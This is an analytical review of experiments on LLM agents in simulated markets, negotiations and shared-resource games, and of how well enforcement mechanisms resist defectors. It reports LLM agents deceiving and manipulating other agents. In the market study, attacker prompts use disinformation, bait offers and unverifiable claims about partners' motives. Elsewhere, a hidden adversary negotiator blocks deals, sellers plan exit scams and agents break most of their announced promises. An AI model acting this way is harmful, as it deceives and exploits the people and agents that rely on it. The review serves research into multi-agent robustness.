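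In the judicial condition, a victim can pay 1 to file a complaint, and an adjudicator checks it against the trading record. A guilty defendant pays 5, of which the victim receives 3. An agent that files a false or invalid complaint pays a further 2.

### Three waves of defectors

Only the original eighteen agents trade in rounds 1 to 50. Four scripted defectors join in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, and all of them stay. From round 151, defectors make up 16 of the 34 agents, or 47%. Ng and Shen average the honest agents' utility in each round and add up the averages to get the totals per honest agent below. The last column compares rounds 151–200 with rounds 1–50.

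| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 51–100, 4 defectors | Rounds 101–150, 8 defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1556 | +13% |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1352 | −1% |
| Governance | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1288 | 0% |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1209 | −11% |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1130 | +6% |
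| Global reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1105 | −10% |
| Judicial | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 | −8% |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 | −15% |

Trade didn't collapse under any of the rules, even when nearly half the agents stole at every opportunity. The communication-only market lost 11%, so memory and messages alone preserved most of the honest agents' gains.

The eight totals were almost in their final order before the first defector arrived. In rounds 1 to 50, mediation ranked first, network rewiring second, judicial seventh and costly sanctions last. The only later changes were that contracting overtook global reputation and the tie between governance and communication-only broke. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well honest agents traded with one another under each set of rules.

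The differences in total partly reflect how well each condition did before the defectors arrived. If mediation and the communication-only condition had both kept their first-phase pace for 200 rounds, mediation would have finished 164 ahead. It finished 347 ahead, so its early pace accounts for a little under half of its lead. Contracting would have finished 188 behind the communication-only condition at first-phase pace, but it finished 79 behind. This gain of 109 after the defectors arrived is the second largest of the seven mechanisms, behind mediation's 183, although contracting's total ranks fifth of the eight conditions.

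The cleanest comparison in the table is between governance and communication only, because they started at exactly the same level. By the last phase, governance was 36 ahead, or 13%. This is what one would expect if governance doesn't hinder honest agents in quiet times and limits thieves when they come. Global reputation, however, fell nearly as much in percentage terms as communication only did. Neighbours in this experiment met all the time, so public scores gave them little new information.

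### How much the thieves took

The communication-only market allows a rough check of the prediction of one theft per pair. Suppose each defector steals one unit, once, from each of about eight honest neighbours. The first four defectors then commit 32 thefts, or 1.8 per honest agent. Each theft leaves the victim 3 worse off than a good exchange, so each honest agent loses about 5 in that phase. If everyone shuns the earlier defectors by the time each new wave arrives, each honest agent loses about 5 more in the second phase and about 11 in the third, for a predicted total of 21.

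The actual shortfall against the first phase was 8, then 20, then 35, a total of 63. That is three times the prediction, and the shortfall grew faster than the number of new defectors. Defectors may have taken several units at a time or robbed the same agents repeatedly. Honest agents may also have traded less with one another, as in the contagion that Kandori described. Or gains may have been falling anyway. The phase totals are consistent with any of these explanations, and distinguishing them would require counts of thefts and of trades between honest agents in each phase.

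### What an honest agent gains by stealing

In the simple exchange of the earlier sections, a thief gains 1 because it never makes the unit it promised. In Ng and Shen's market, agents produce before they trade, so an agent answering an offer has usually already made the goods it is supposed to hand over.

Suppose an agent has made one unit of A and is offered one unit of B for it. The agent earns 3 − 1 = 2 whether it accepts or defects, but if it defects, it also keeps the unit of A, which it can't consume. Spoilage then reduces that unit to 0.8, which is rounded down to zero. Unless the agent finds another use for the unit in the same round, it gains nothing by defecting.

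Ren and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma between two agents requires that cheating a cooperative partner yield more than cooperating with it, and that being cheated yield less than mutual defection. In the example, cheating and cooperating both yield 2. Mutual defection and being cheated also have equal payoffs, because an agent that has made a unit loses 1 whether a thief takes it or it spoils. So a one-unit swap without a second buyer is not a social dilemma once the goods exist.

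A thief can also gain in other circumstances. An agent that plans a theft before the production step saves the 1 it would have spent. If it has already produced and a second partner is waiting, it can trade the unit it kept for another good worth 3, although it could have produced an extra unit for that trade at a cost of 1. Larger stocks also lose a smaller share to spoilage. One of two kept units survives, as do four of five, and each surviving unit saves 1 in production the next round. So the gain from an unplanned theft is often between 0 and 1 per unit, while the victim loses 3 compared with an honest exchange.

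Agents may not have worked this out. Their prompt describes defection as receiving the offered goods and giving nothing, and it mentions the loss of 20% per round but not the rounding. Still, honest agents had much less reason to cheat than describing the market as a social dilemma suggests. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how LLM agents cope with defectors than of what keeps them from defecting themselves.

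In the mediation run, agents sent 57.8% of trades through the mediator. The other 42.2%, about 3,500 direct trades, had a defection rate of 0.0%. Ng and Shen suggest that honest agents delivered in direct trades because their partners could have used the mediator instead. But honest agents with little to gain from theft might have delivered anyway, and there is no published defection rate for the communication-only market to compare with. If the 0.0% covers all direct trades and not just those between honest agents, then up to sixteen defectors managed at most one theft through direct trade in 150 rounds.

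### Why mediation came first

Ng and Shen attribute mediation's success to guaranteed execution at no cost. That explains why honest agents might lose little to thieves, but not why they earned more as thieves arrived. Perfect protection would only have kept their utility at 359 per phase, but it rose to 407.

The rise must have another source. Agents may have become better at using the mediator as their trading records grew, in which case utility would have risen without any defectors. They may also have obtained goods from the defectors, who had to produce something to use as bait. Or this run may have gone well by chance. Ng and Shen report that utility dipped after each wave and recovered within 10 to 20 rounds, but the fifty-round totals are too coarse to show this. Recovery would only return utility to its earlier level, so a climb well above that level suggests that something else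 was changing at the same time.

The wording of the prompt may also contribute to mediation's lead, since Ye and colleagues found that wording alone can shift cooperation a great deal. In the mediation condition, the prompt describes delegation as the agent's strongest tool against defection and advises using it with partners who have cheated before. Agents in the communication-only market have no mediator and get no such advice. Giving them equally direct advice, such as to avoid partners who have cheated, would show how much of mediation's lead comes from the mediator itself. When agents design the mediator, the prompt also contains a filled-in example that carries out the trade if both sides delegate and cancels it if only one does. This is the safe design, so the experiment shows little about whether agents would have found it themselves.

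Earnings were also less equal under mediation than under governance. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one agent earns everything, was 0.221 under mediation and 0.068 under governance. The average total under mediation was 1556, and two honest agents picked at random differed by about 730 on average, compared with about 185 under governance. The poorest agents may have done better under governance, even though the average total was 17% lower.

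### Trade counts and contracts

Ng and Shen argue that mediation beat contracting because it involved less friction, and that utility rises with the number of trades. They cite 8,330 trades under mediation and 2,717 under contracting. The communication-only market had more trades than either, but its agents earned less than those under mediation.

| Rules | Trades | Total per honest agent | Honest agents' combined utility per trade |
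|---|---|---|---|
| Communication only | 12,563 | 1209 | 1.7 |
| Mediation | 8,330 | 1556 | 3.4 |
| Contracting | 2,717 | 1130 | 7.5 |

The last column multiplies each total by eighteen agents and divides by the number of trades. When two honest agents swap one unit each and both consume what they receive, they earn 4 together. The communication-only market averaged well under half of that per trade. Agents there may have produced goods that nobody took, lost goods to thieves, or made swaps that created no value. For example, two makers of A gain nothing by swapping a unit of B for a unit of C, because each values both goods at 3. Under contracting the average was above 4, so agents must have exchanged larger quantities at a time, unless other income raised the total. They earned 93% as much as agents in the communication-only market, with less than a quarter as many trades.

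The number of trades is therefore a poor measure of how well a market works. Contracting did perform 15% worse in the first phase, and friction is a reasonable explanation. Ng and Shen report that agents created 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were rejected and 725 expired without an answer. They suggest that agents saw the penalty as a risk and could just as well trade directly. But agents broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due and honoured the other 2,622. If every honoured contract counts as one trade, only 95 of the 2,717 trades took place without a contract. If agents had avoided contracts because direct trade was easier, they should have traded directly far more often.

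The 21.3% breach rate, which Ng and Shen say eroded trust, comes from the 708 broken contracts. How to interpret that rate depends on who broke them. A scripted defector breaks every contract it signs. An honest agent has no good reason to break one, because the penalty of 6 is more than it could earn with the goods it keeps, but it might still promise goods that it then fails to produce.

Ng and Shen don't report how many of the 708 breaches were by defectors. If all of them were, defectors paid honest agents 708 × 6 = 4,248, or 236 per honest agent, which is about a fifth of what honest agents earned under contracting in the whole run. The breach rate would then show that the penalties were working, and the payments could account for all of contracting's rise between the first phase and the last. If the breaches were between honest agents, the payments cancelled out in the average and the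 breaches were a real failure of trade.

They also describe mediation as the only mechanism whose utility rises as defectors join. It is the only one whose utility rose in every phase, but utility under contracting also rose, from 271 to 287, and stayed near that level. Contracts may well have protected honest agents, as theory predicts, while slowing their everyday trade. That would make these results more consistent with those of Tewolde and colleagues, who found contracts among the most effective mechanisms in much simpler games.

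### Sanctions and complaints

Ng and Shen attribute the last-place finish of costly sanctions to free-riding, in which each agent would rather leave the costly work of punishing thieves to others, so too few punishments take place. The same model's behaviour in another experiment gives this some support. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 in groups of seven over fifteen rounds, the agents chose the institution with sanctions 98% of the time but gave only about one punishment for every twenty rewards. Ng and Shen's agents, however, could not reward anyone.

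But free-riding can't explain the low utility. If nobody used sanctions, nobody would lose utility to them, and the market should earn about as much as with communication only. In the first phase, before there were any scripted defectors to punish, it earned 189, compared with 318 with communication only. Honest agents punishing each other would better explain a gap of this size. When one spends 1 to punish another, the two lose 4 between them, so an average of about 32 spent per agent over fifty rounds would account for the whole difference. Agents could also have traded less because they feared punishment. A count of the sanctions, and of who received them, would settle which explanation is right.

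The explanation for the judicial condition has the same weakness. Ng and Shen say that the filing fee and the fine for false complaints kept agents from using the procedure. Yet a robbed agent that files a valid complaint pays 1 and receives 3. Even an agent unsure of the verdict gains on average by filing if its chance of success is above 60%. If agents did avoid the procedure, they would again have been in the same position as agents with communication only, but they earned 35% less in the first phase. Frequent false complaints could produce such a loss, since each one costs 3.

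Ng and Shen argue elsewhere that each wave permanently damaged both markets, because sanctioning costs and filing fees grow with the number of thieves. That explanation can't be right if agents rarely paid those costs. The claim of damage also conflicts with the result in the judicial market, where utility rose from 206 to 242 after the first wave.

They conclude more broadly that preventing theft works better than punishing it. The mediation results support this, and the results for costly sanctions and complaints are consistent with it. Governance, however, punishes agents only after the fact, yet it finished ahead of contracting and the communication-only condition. Unlike the two worst mechanisms, governance applies punishment through a fixed rule, at no cost to the victim and without any decision by the agents.

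### What "robust" means here

Ng and Shen's definition of adversarial robustness requires honest agents to have positive cumulative utility under the strongest optimised attack. It also compares the market with one that has no mechanism under the same attack.

The requirement of positive utility is easy to meet. All eight markets in the table meet it under the scripted attack, including the one with costly sanctions, which earned less than half as much as mediation. An agent that delivered to everyone and remembered nothing would probably meet it too. With 16 defectors among its 33 possible partners, it would earn an average of 2 − 3 × 16/33, or about 0.5, per exchange. Such an agent loses utility on average only when more than two thirds of its partners are defectors. An agent can also guarantee itself zero by producing nothing. Cumulative utility falls below zero only if agents keep making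 goods for defectors, or for nobody, long enough to use up what they earned before.

The comparison with the market without a mechanism is more demanding. Mediation, network rewiring and governance pass it in the first phase, and the other four mechanisms fail. But the definition refers to the strongest optimised attack, and Ng and Shen test only mediation in their second phase, where LLM-driven attackers replace the scripts. They have no communication-only run under those attacks for comparison. A stricter test would require honest agents to keep a stated share, say 90%, of what they earn in an otherwise identical run without adversaries.

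### One run per condition

Ng and Shen did not run any of the eight markets for 200 rounds without defectors. The number of defectors grows as the rounds go on, so the effect of the attack can't be separated from the effects of learning, longer trading records or slow drift. The first phase also includes the opening rounds, when no agent has any record of the others, which may make later phases look better by comparison.

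Each row of the table comes from a single run, a limitation Ng and Shen acknowledge. The eighteen agents in a run trade with one another, so their results aren't eighteen independent tests of a mechanism. The network was also random in each run, so some conditions may have had a more favourable one. The *global reputation* result suggests how much of a difference between conditions could be due to chance or wording. This mechanism only adds information and charges nothing, yet honest agents earned 11% less with it in the first phase than with communication only. Sixteen defectors also reduced utility in the communication-only market by 11%.

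Repeated runs of another game offer a second way to judge the differences between conditions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 five times and found an average payoff of 45.71 per round with a standard deviation of 3.07, or about 7%. If Ng and Shen's totals varied as much from run to run, two single runs under identical rules could easily differ by up to 19%. Mediation's 29% lead over communication only would exceed that, as would the deficits of the judicial and sanctions markets, but its 15% lead over network rewiring would not. Among the five conditions from network rewiring to global reputation, only the gaps between network rewiring and the last two would exceed 19%.

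Other researchers do repeat such simulations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times in the study behind the governance rule. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs of a simulated online forum because a single run gives no measure of uncertainty. Using the same random draws to test each set of rules can also make comparisons more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that this helps when draws that improve results under one set of rules tend to improve them under the other. Ng and Shen could use the same networks in all eight conditions, although the model's own randomness would remain.

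No replication appears to have been published. Ng and Shen propose repeated runs, smaller models and combinations of mechanisms as next steps. The choice of model matters because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found large differences between models in their game. DeepSeek-V3 contributed an average of 14.3 of 20 tokens to the common pool, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, contributed 5.4. A market of agents that free-ride as readily as o1-mini might depend much more on enforcement.

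The experiment also can't show how much memory contributes, because every agent has its trading record in every condition. Measuring this would require a market in which agents see no past trades, or only one or two rounds. The experiment doesn't test whitewashing either, because the defectors keep their names throughout.

Finally, every newcomer in the experiment is a defector. An agent that refused to trade with any newcomer would have done well, and the results would not show how much harm that policy does when honest newcomers arrive. Governance could make things worse for honest newcomers. If nobody trusted one, it would complete fewer than two trades in five rounds, and the monitor would warn it, fine it and eventually suspend it for failing to trade.

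## Experiments with adversaries who persuade or hide their aim

The scripted defectors in the first phase of Ng and Shen's study cheated in every trade and never tried to influence anyone. In the second phase, they were replaced with LLM agents that could choose whom to approach and what to say. These attackers ran on DeepSeek-V3, like the honest agents, and joined in three waves, as the scripted defectors had. Ng and Shen wrote six versions of the attackers' instructions, revising them each time after seeing where the last version had failed. They tested all six against mediation, which had ranked first in the first phase.

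| Version | Approach | Total per honest agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple instructions to sabotage the market | 1773 | +14.0% |
| 2 | General disinformation | 1489 | −4.3% |
| 3 | Disinformation tied to real trades | 1452 | −6.7% |
| 4 | Attacks on the best-connected agents | 1519 | −2.4% |
| 5 | Lies to both sides of a trading pair | 1519 | −2.4% |
| 6 | Claims about motives, plus bait offers | 1350 | −13.3% |

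The last column compares each total with the 1556 that honest agents earned under mediation when the defectors were scripted.

### Claims that nobody can check

In version 6, attackers sent private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim about why the other agent had made it. They also made large bait offers that used up the goods and attention of anyone who responded. Over 150 rounds they made 766 bait offers and sent 1,099 such messages, which is about 61 messages per honest agent, or one every two or three rounds.

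Ng and Shen argue that these messages worked because nobody could disprove them. An agent can check a false report of a theft against the trading record, but the record can't disprove a claim about motives. Later good behaviour can't either, since a partner who delivers every time may still have a hidden plan. This explanation assumes that honest agents can look up other agents' trades. If they had only their own tallies, as the printed prompt suggests, they couldn't check a factual lie about two other agents either.

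In rounds 51 to 100, when the market contained only four attackers, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 in the run with scripted defectors. Trades under mediation were worth an average of 3.4 to honest agents in the first phase. At that value, each honest agent lost about 103 from the 545 missing trades, half of version 6's total shortfall of 206.

The mediator could have made those trades safe, whatever the partner's motives. But a mediator can only carry out trades that agents still want to make, so it cannot help two honest agents who have stopped making each other offers.

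It is less clear that the messages caused the fall. Version 6 introduced bait offers and claims about motives together, and Ng and Shen did not test either alone. An agent that loses goods to a thief has fewer left to trade with honest partners, so bait could reduce honest trade without making anyone suspicious. One run with only the messages and another with only the bait would help separate the two effects.

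### Did the attacks bend the market?

Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", because honest agents' utility stayed positive in every round under version 6. That is an easy test to pass, as the previous section explained. The evidence that the attacks harmed the market is also weak.

Each version had a single run, and version 1 raised utility slightly more than version 6 lowered it. Ng and Shen suggest that the version 1 attackers became extra trading partners. That may be right, but changes of this size in either direction could also have other causes, including chance.

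The six totals average 1517, 2.5% below the scripted run, with a standard deviation of 9%. If identical runs varied by the 7% that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in their game, the worst of six would typically fall about 9% below the average, and Version 6 is 11% below. Versions 4 and 5 have exactly the same total, which would be a surprising coincidence for two separate runs.

If the market had kept its first-phase pace of 359 throughout, it would have reached 1436. Five of the six attacked markets finished above that, and version 6 finished 6% below it. A better test would compare rounds 1 to 50 across all the runs. No attacker had arrived by then, so any differences would show how much the market varies without attackers.

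The reported recovery within 10 to 20 rounds of each wave is also uncertain, because Ng and Shen read it from a plot and set no threshold for recovery. The total for version 6 allows a rough check. Suppose the market earned 359 in the first phase and each dip closed steadily over twenty rounds. Honest agents would then finish with 1350 if each wave initially cut their utility by about 40%, so the claim is plausible if recovery means returning to the level before the first wave. In the scripted run, however, utility kept rising after the waves. To return to that higher path within twenty rounds and still finish with 1350, the market would have had to lose about 86% of its utility at the start of each wave, so a lasting loss seems more likely.

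Ng and Shen report results for version 6 only against mediation. They note that its total of 1350 still exceeds most first-phase totals, but the first-phase markets faced scripted defectors. The same messages might do more harm under network rewiring, where a suspicious agent can cut a link, or under governance, which penalises agents for trading too little.

### A negotiator who wants no deal

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues repeated each condition ten times, so their results give a much better idea of how much chance affects the outcomes. In their framework, TASMAN, the same five parties, including a delivery company, a transport department and a couriers' guild, hold twenty negotiations about city projects. Each negotiation covers five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. Every party has its own private score for each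 deal, up to 100, and a minimum score below which it is better off with no deal. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to fifteen rounds, and the first deal that four of the five accept is final.

One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. It has a plausible public role, but its minimum is above 100, so no deal can satisfy it. It cannot block a deal alone, because the votes of the four honest parties are enough to pass one. Every negotiation has between seven and ten deals that all four could accept. The adversary therefore succeeds only if nobody proposes any of these deals, or if at least one honest party rejects every one that is proposed.

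In the main setting, two honest parties are hard bargainers who hold out for more than their minimum, and the other two are more willing to compromise. A second setting has one hard bargainer and different private scores.

After each negotiation, every honest party updates a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. All scores start at 0.5. The parties don't see transcripts of earlier negotiations, so these scores are their only record of them.

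### Three ways to score trust

Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the trust scores. In the free-form method, the model picks its own criteria and rates each party's conduct in the latest negotiation. The new score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times this rating.

The rubric method uses the same update, but the rating comes from five fixed measures:

- how often the party's rejection helped sink a deal that one more vote would have passed
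- how much support its own proposals received
- how often it rejected deals that most others accepted
- how often its own proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The model works out each measure and decides how much weight to give it.

In the third method, the model only counts good and bad acts, and a program calculates the score. This is an adaptation of the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002. Keeping a commitment is an example of a good act, while demanding an option and then rejecting it once it is offered is a bad one. The program turns the counts for each negotiation into shares that add up to 1. It multiplies all earlier evidence by 0.9 and adds the new shares. If r is the accumulated good evidence and s the accumulated bad evidence, then

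trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Suppose a party commits one good act and three bad ones in the first negotiation. Then r = 0.25 and s = 0.75, and trust falls from 0.5 to 1.25/3 = 0.42. If it commits only bad acts in the second negotiation, r = 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and s = 0.9 × 0.75 + 1 = 1.675, so trust falls to 1.225/3.9 = 0.31. A party with only good acts would reach 0.67 after one negotiation and 0.74 after two. Because old evidence is multiplied by 0.9 at each negotiation, r + s never reaches 10, and trust stays between 1/12 and 11/12.

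The conversion to shares ignores how much harm each act did, so nine small favours and one serious betrayal in the same negotiation count as 0.9 good and 0.1 bad. This would matter more in trade, where a seller could exploit it by delivering nine small orders and stealing a large one.

### Most agents identify the adversary

Sarker and colleagues count the adversary as detected when an honest party trusts it least among the other parties. Random rankings would detect it a quarter of the time. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, honest parties using Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash or xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast detected the adversary in 82.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

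The best method differed between the two models. Averaged over all twenty negotiations, Gemini detected the adversary about 98% of the time with free-form scores but 74% to 77% of the time with the rubric. Grok did best with the rubric, at 95% to 97%, and worst with free-form scores, at 75% to 89%. With the beta method, both models detected the adversary 89% to 95% of the time, which makes it the safest choice when nobody knows which method suits a model.

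Free-form scoring can give an adversary that always says no credit for being consistent. The models put most weight on whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise, and very little on whether it obstructed deals. In one condition, Grok's hard bargainers gave the adversary an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the parties readier to compromise. The hard bargainers often described its steady rejections as a sign of reliability.

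### Agreement depends on how agents use the scores

Detecting the adversary did not reliably lead to more deals. Sarker and colleagues compared parties without trust scores, parties that saw their scores with only a definition, and parties that also got advice on using them. The ranges below cover the three scoring methods.

| Honest parties' model and setting | No scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
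|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

Scores alone did not significantly raise agreement in any condition. Scores with advice raised Grok's agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points compared with no scores. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points, but advice made no significant difference to Gemini once it had the scores. The evidence that agents need to be told how to use trust therefore comes mainly from Grok.

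Control runs tested whether the advice works without accurate scores. Compared with having no scores, fixing every score at 0.5 lowered agreement by about 5 points in three of the four combinations of model and setting. Random scores produced changes ranging from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 10, and none was significant. The 10-point rise was for Grok in the setting with one hard bargainer, where accurate free-form scores raised agreement by 23 points, so some of that gain may come from the advice itself or from chance.

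Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under any instructions for using them, minus the rate it actually reaches. The gap measures how much the model underuses its scores. Nobody can test every instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase.

They therefore gave Grok agents the advice along with scores that other Grok agents had formed without it. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% with beta scores, from 37.0% to 65.0% with rubric scores and from 45.0% to 61.5% with free-form scores. The gap with beta scores was thus at least 30.5 points, and better use of the same information would have prevented 47% of the failed negotiations. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

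### Why detection does not stop the damage

Many negotiations fell one honest vote short. An honest party proposed a deal that all four could accept, but another honest party, bargaining hard, rejected it along with the adversary. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores, and in up to 48% of Grok's.

The hard bargainer had usually identified the adversary. A deal needs four votes, so an agent that expects the adversary to vote no should realise that its own vote decides the outcome. Agents realised this in only 0.8% of these cases. More often, they treated the expected rejection as proof that the deal was already lost and held out for a better one. Advice helped Grok because its hard bargainers began to reason that the adversary would keep blocking deals and that they should settle with the others. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or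 overrode their trust scores in most of these decisions.

Agents also rejected good offers because of who had made them. They accepted 15% to 28% of the adversary's proposals, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest parties. Once a deal passes, every party gets its score for that deal, whoever proposed it, so distrust alone is a poor reason to reject an acceptable proposal. Rejecting it makes sense if a better deal is likely to follow. As in the mediated market, agents worried about motives that the rules had made largely irrelevant.

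Accurate trust scores can make results worse. When Grok ran without its reasoning mode, rubric scores with advice let it detect the adversary 93.5% of the time, but agreement fell from 66.5% to 41.0% and the honest parties' average gain above their minimum fell from 7.2 to 3.8 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of negotiations without any trust scores, so the adversary could do little harm.

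A population that agrees easily can limit an adversary's influence, but it may also accept bad deals. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, and in about two thirds of them a party accepted less than its own minimum.

TASMAN's adversary is present from the first negotiation, so the honest parties never build trust without it, and there is no earlier period to compare against to measure how far cooperation falls. The honest parties also can't exclude the adversary or negotiate with someone else. In a market, an agent that recognises a thief can stop trading with it, so detection may help more there than in these negotiations.

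Sarker and colleagues varied everyone's starting trust score, using Grok with free-form scores and advice. Starting at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raised detection by 14 points, but agreement did not clearly differ (51.5% with the low start and 53.5% with the high one). For a group that admits strangers, this suggests that initial suspicion can help identify an adversary without improving agreement. But everyone in these runs, including the honest parties, started with the same score, so the runs did not test a group whose members trust each other and distrust only newcomers.

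### Adversaries who earn trust first

An adversary that joins a market partway through could trade honestly until others rely on it and then start stealing. No trading experiment with LLM agents appears to have injected such an adversary, but several studies cover parts of the problem.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) models theft by trusted agents in markets where a better reputation brings more business. A trusted agent can take more in a single theft, but it loses more future income if it has to start again with no reputation. Reputation therefore deters theft best when new identities are costly, as Friedman and Resnick also found, and when trust takes a long time to rebuild.

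In the simple exchange described earlier, an adversary that earns trust through honest trades benefits its partner first. The partner gains 2 from each honest one-unit trade and loses 1 for each unit it later delivers for nothing. After n honest trades, the adversary must steal more than 2n units to leave the partner worse off than if the two had never met. After five trades, for example, it must steal more than ten units. The danger therefore depends on how quickly agents raise the amount they entrust to a partner.

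A TASMAN trust score would also fall slowly after a long period of good behaviour. If a party behaves perfectly for twenty negotiations and then commits only bad acts, its beta score falls from 0.91 to 0.82 after the first bad negotiation and drops below 0.5 only after the sixth. If the other parties still have perfect records, the party counts as detected after the first bad negotiation, although 0.82 still looks like a reliable partner's score. Under the free-form update, a party that starts at 0.9 and receives ratings of zero falls below 0.5 after two negotiations. The beta method was the more dependable of the two against an adversary who obstructed from the start, but it might respond too slowly to one who changes.

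*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) stud ​ies how trust forms and breaks in a cooperative game. Four agents try to escape by assembling a password, and each can pay a coin to check part of the solution instead of relying on a teammate. One teammate is a script whose reliability Chen controls. When the script was always right, four of the six models tested made 60% to 85% fewer checks than agents with no memory of earlier games.

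In one condition, the scripted teammate was right in three games and then wrong in the next two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when the teammate never failed and 4.9 with no memory. These averages exclude the games in which the teammate was wrong.

After an early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the teammate who had failed, while the two Claude models kept spreading theirs across the whole team, including teammates who had made no mistakes. In a market, this broader caution could reduce trade between honest agents after a theft, even if the thief never tried to turn them against one another.

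The timing of failures also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents directed 57% of their checks at the unreliable teammate after two consecutive early failures, but 24% when the two failures were far apart, about the same as after a single failure. A thief might therefore attract less suspicion by spacing out its thefts. However, Chen's scripted teammate gains nothing from its wrong answers, and agents have to infer that an answer was wrong, while a trader who receives nothing in return for its goods has much clearer evidence.

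### Honest agents can hide their aims too

Agents without hostile instructions may also build trust and then exploit it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-4o agents in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers rely on advertisements and ratings. Selling a low-quality item as a high-quality one earns the seller 6 instead of the 4 it would earn honestly, and the buyer loses 4. When asked about their plans, all sellers intended to exploit a known final round, and 63.4% intended to return under a new identity. These figures measure stated intentions, not actual cheating. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, an agent did act on a similar incentive, raising its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25, its most profitable choice, in the final round.

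*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied repeated markets for expert services with GPT-5.1 agents. Buyers entered once prices were low enough, even when the pricing gave sellers a reason to cheat them. Fraud was frequent, and buyers did too little to punish it. An adversary in such a market could attract victims by charging less, perhaps without earning their trust first.

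Broken promises do not reliably identify adversaries either. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents wrote private plans, announced what they would do and then acted, over ten rounds. In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each was tempted to order an expensive meal that the others would help pay for. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game and Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4%. In more than 90% of these cases, the private plan already included the false announcement.

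However, GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises by ordering expensive meals, which left everyone worse off, while Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which was best for the group. A rule that treated every broken promise as a betrayal would have penalised both. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of this game but only 6% in the second, so a group that judged it by its first promise would have rejected a partner that soon became much more reliable.

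## Experiments with greedy newcomers in shared-resource games

Much of the other evidence on greedy agents in cooperating groups comes from games without trade. The agents harvest a shared stock of fish, grass or apples, which grows back only if they leave enough. One agent that takes too much can ruin the stock for everyone, so these games show how newcomers affect a group that cannot easily avoid them.

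### The lake and its limit

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishery version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, and the program carries out all five choices at once. The agents then see every catch and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

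A full lake can supply 50 tons of fish a month, or 10 per agent, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. Agents that keep to this limit catch 120 tons each over the year. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they end the year with 20 tons each. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with shepherds sharing a pasture and the other with factory owners polluting a river.

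GPT-4o did best of the models tested, preserving the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. It seems to have failed in the others partly because it didn't work out how much each agent could take without shrinking the stock. When Piatti and colleagues added one sentence stating that limit, GPT-4o groups preserved the resource in all 15 runs.

### A fifth fisher arrives

In their newcomer test, Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine and then added a fifth. Its instructions described an agent that wanted to make money, did not care whether any fish remained and was willing to break the rules. It had no information about the earlier months. The researchers ran each version five times.

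Across the three versions, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% without a newcomer to 33.3% with one. Average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and the average gain per agent from 66.0 to 34.8 units. Equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7, where 100 means all agents take the same amount. The results differed widely between the versions.

| Version | Runs that survived, without → with newcomer | Months survived | Equality |
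|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 98.0 → 85.8 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 94.7 → 86.7 |
| Pollution | 2 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 90.5 → 42.7 |

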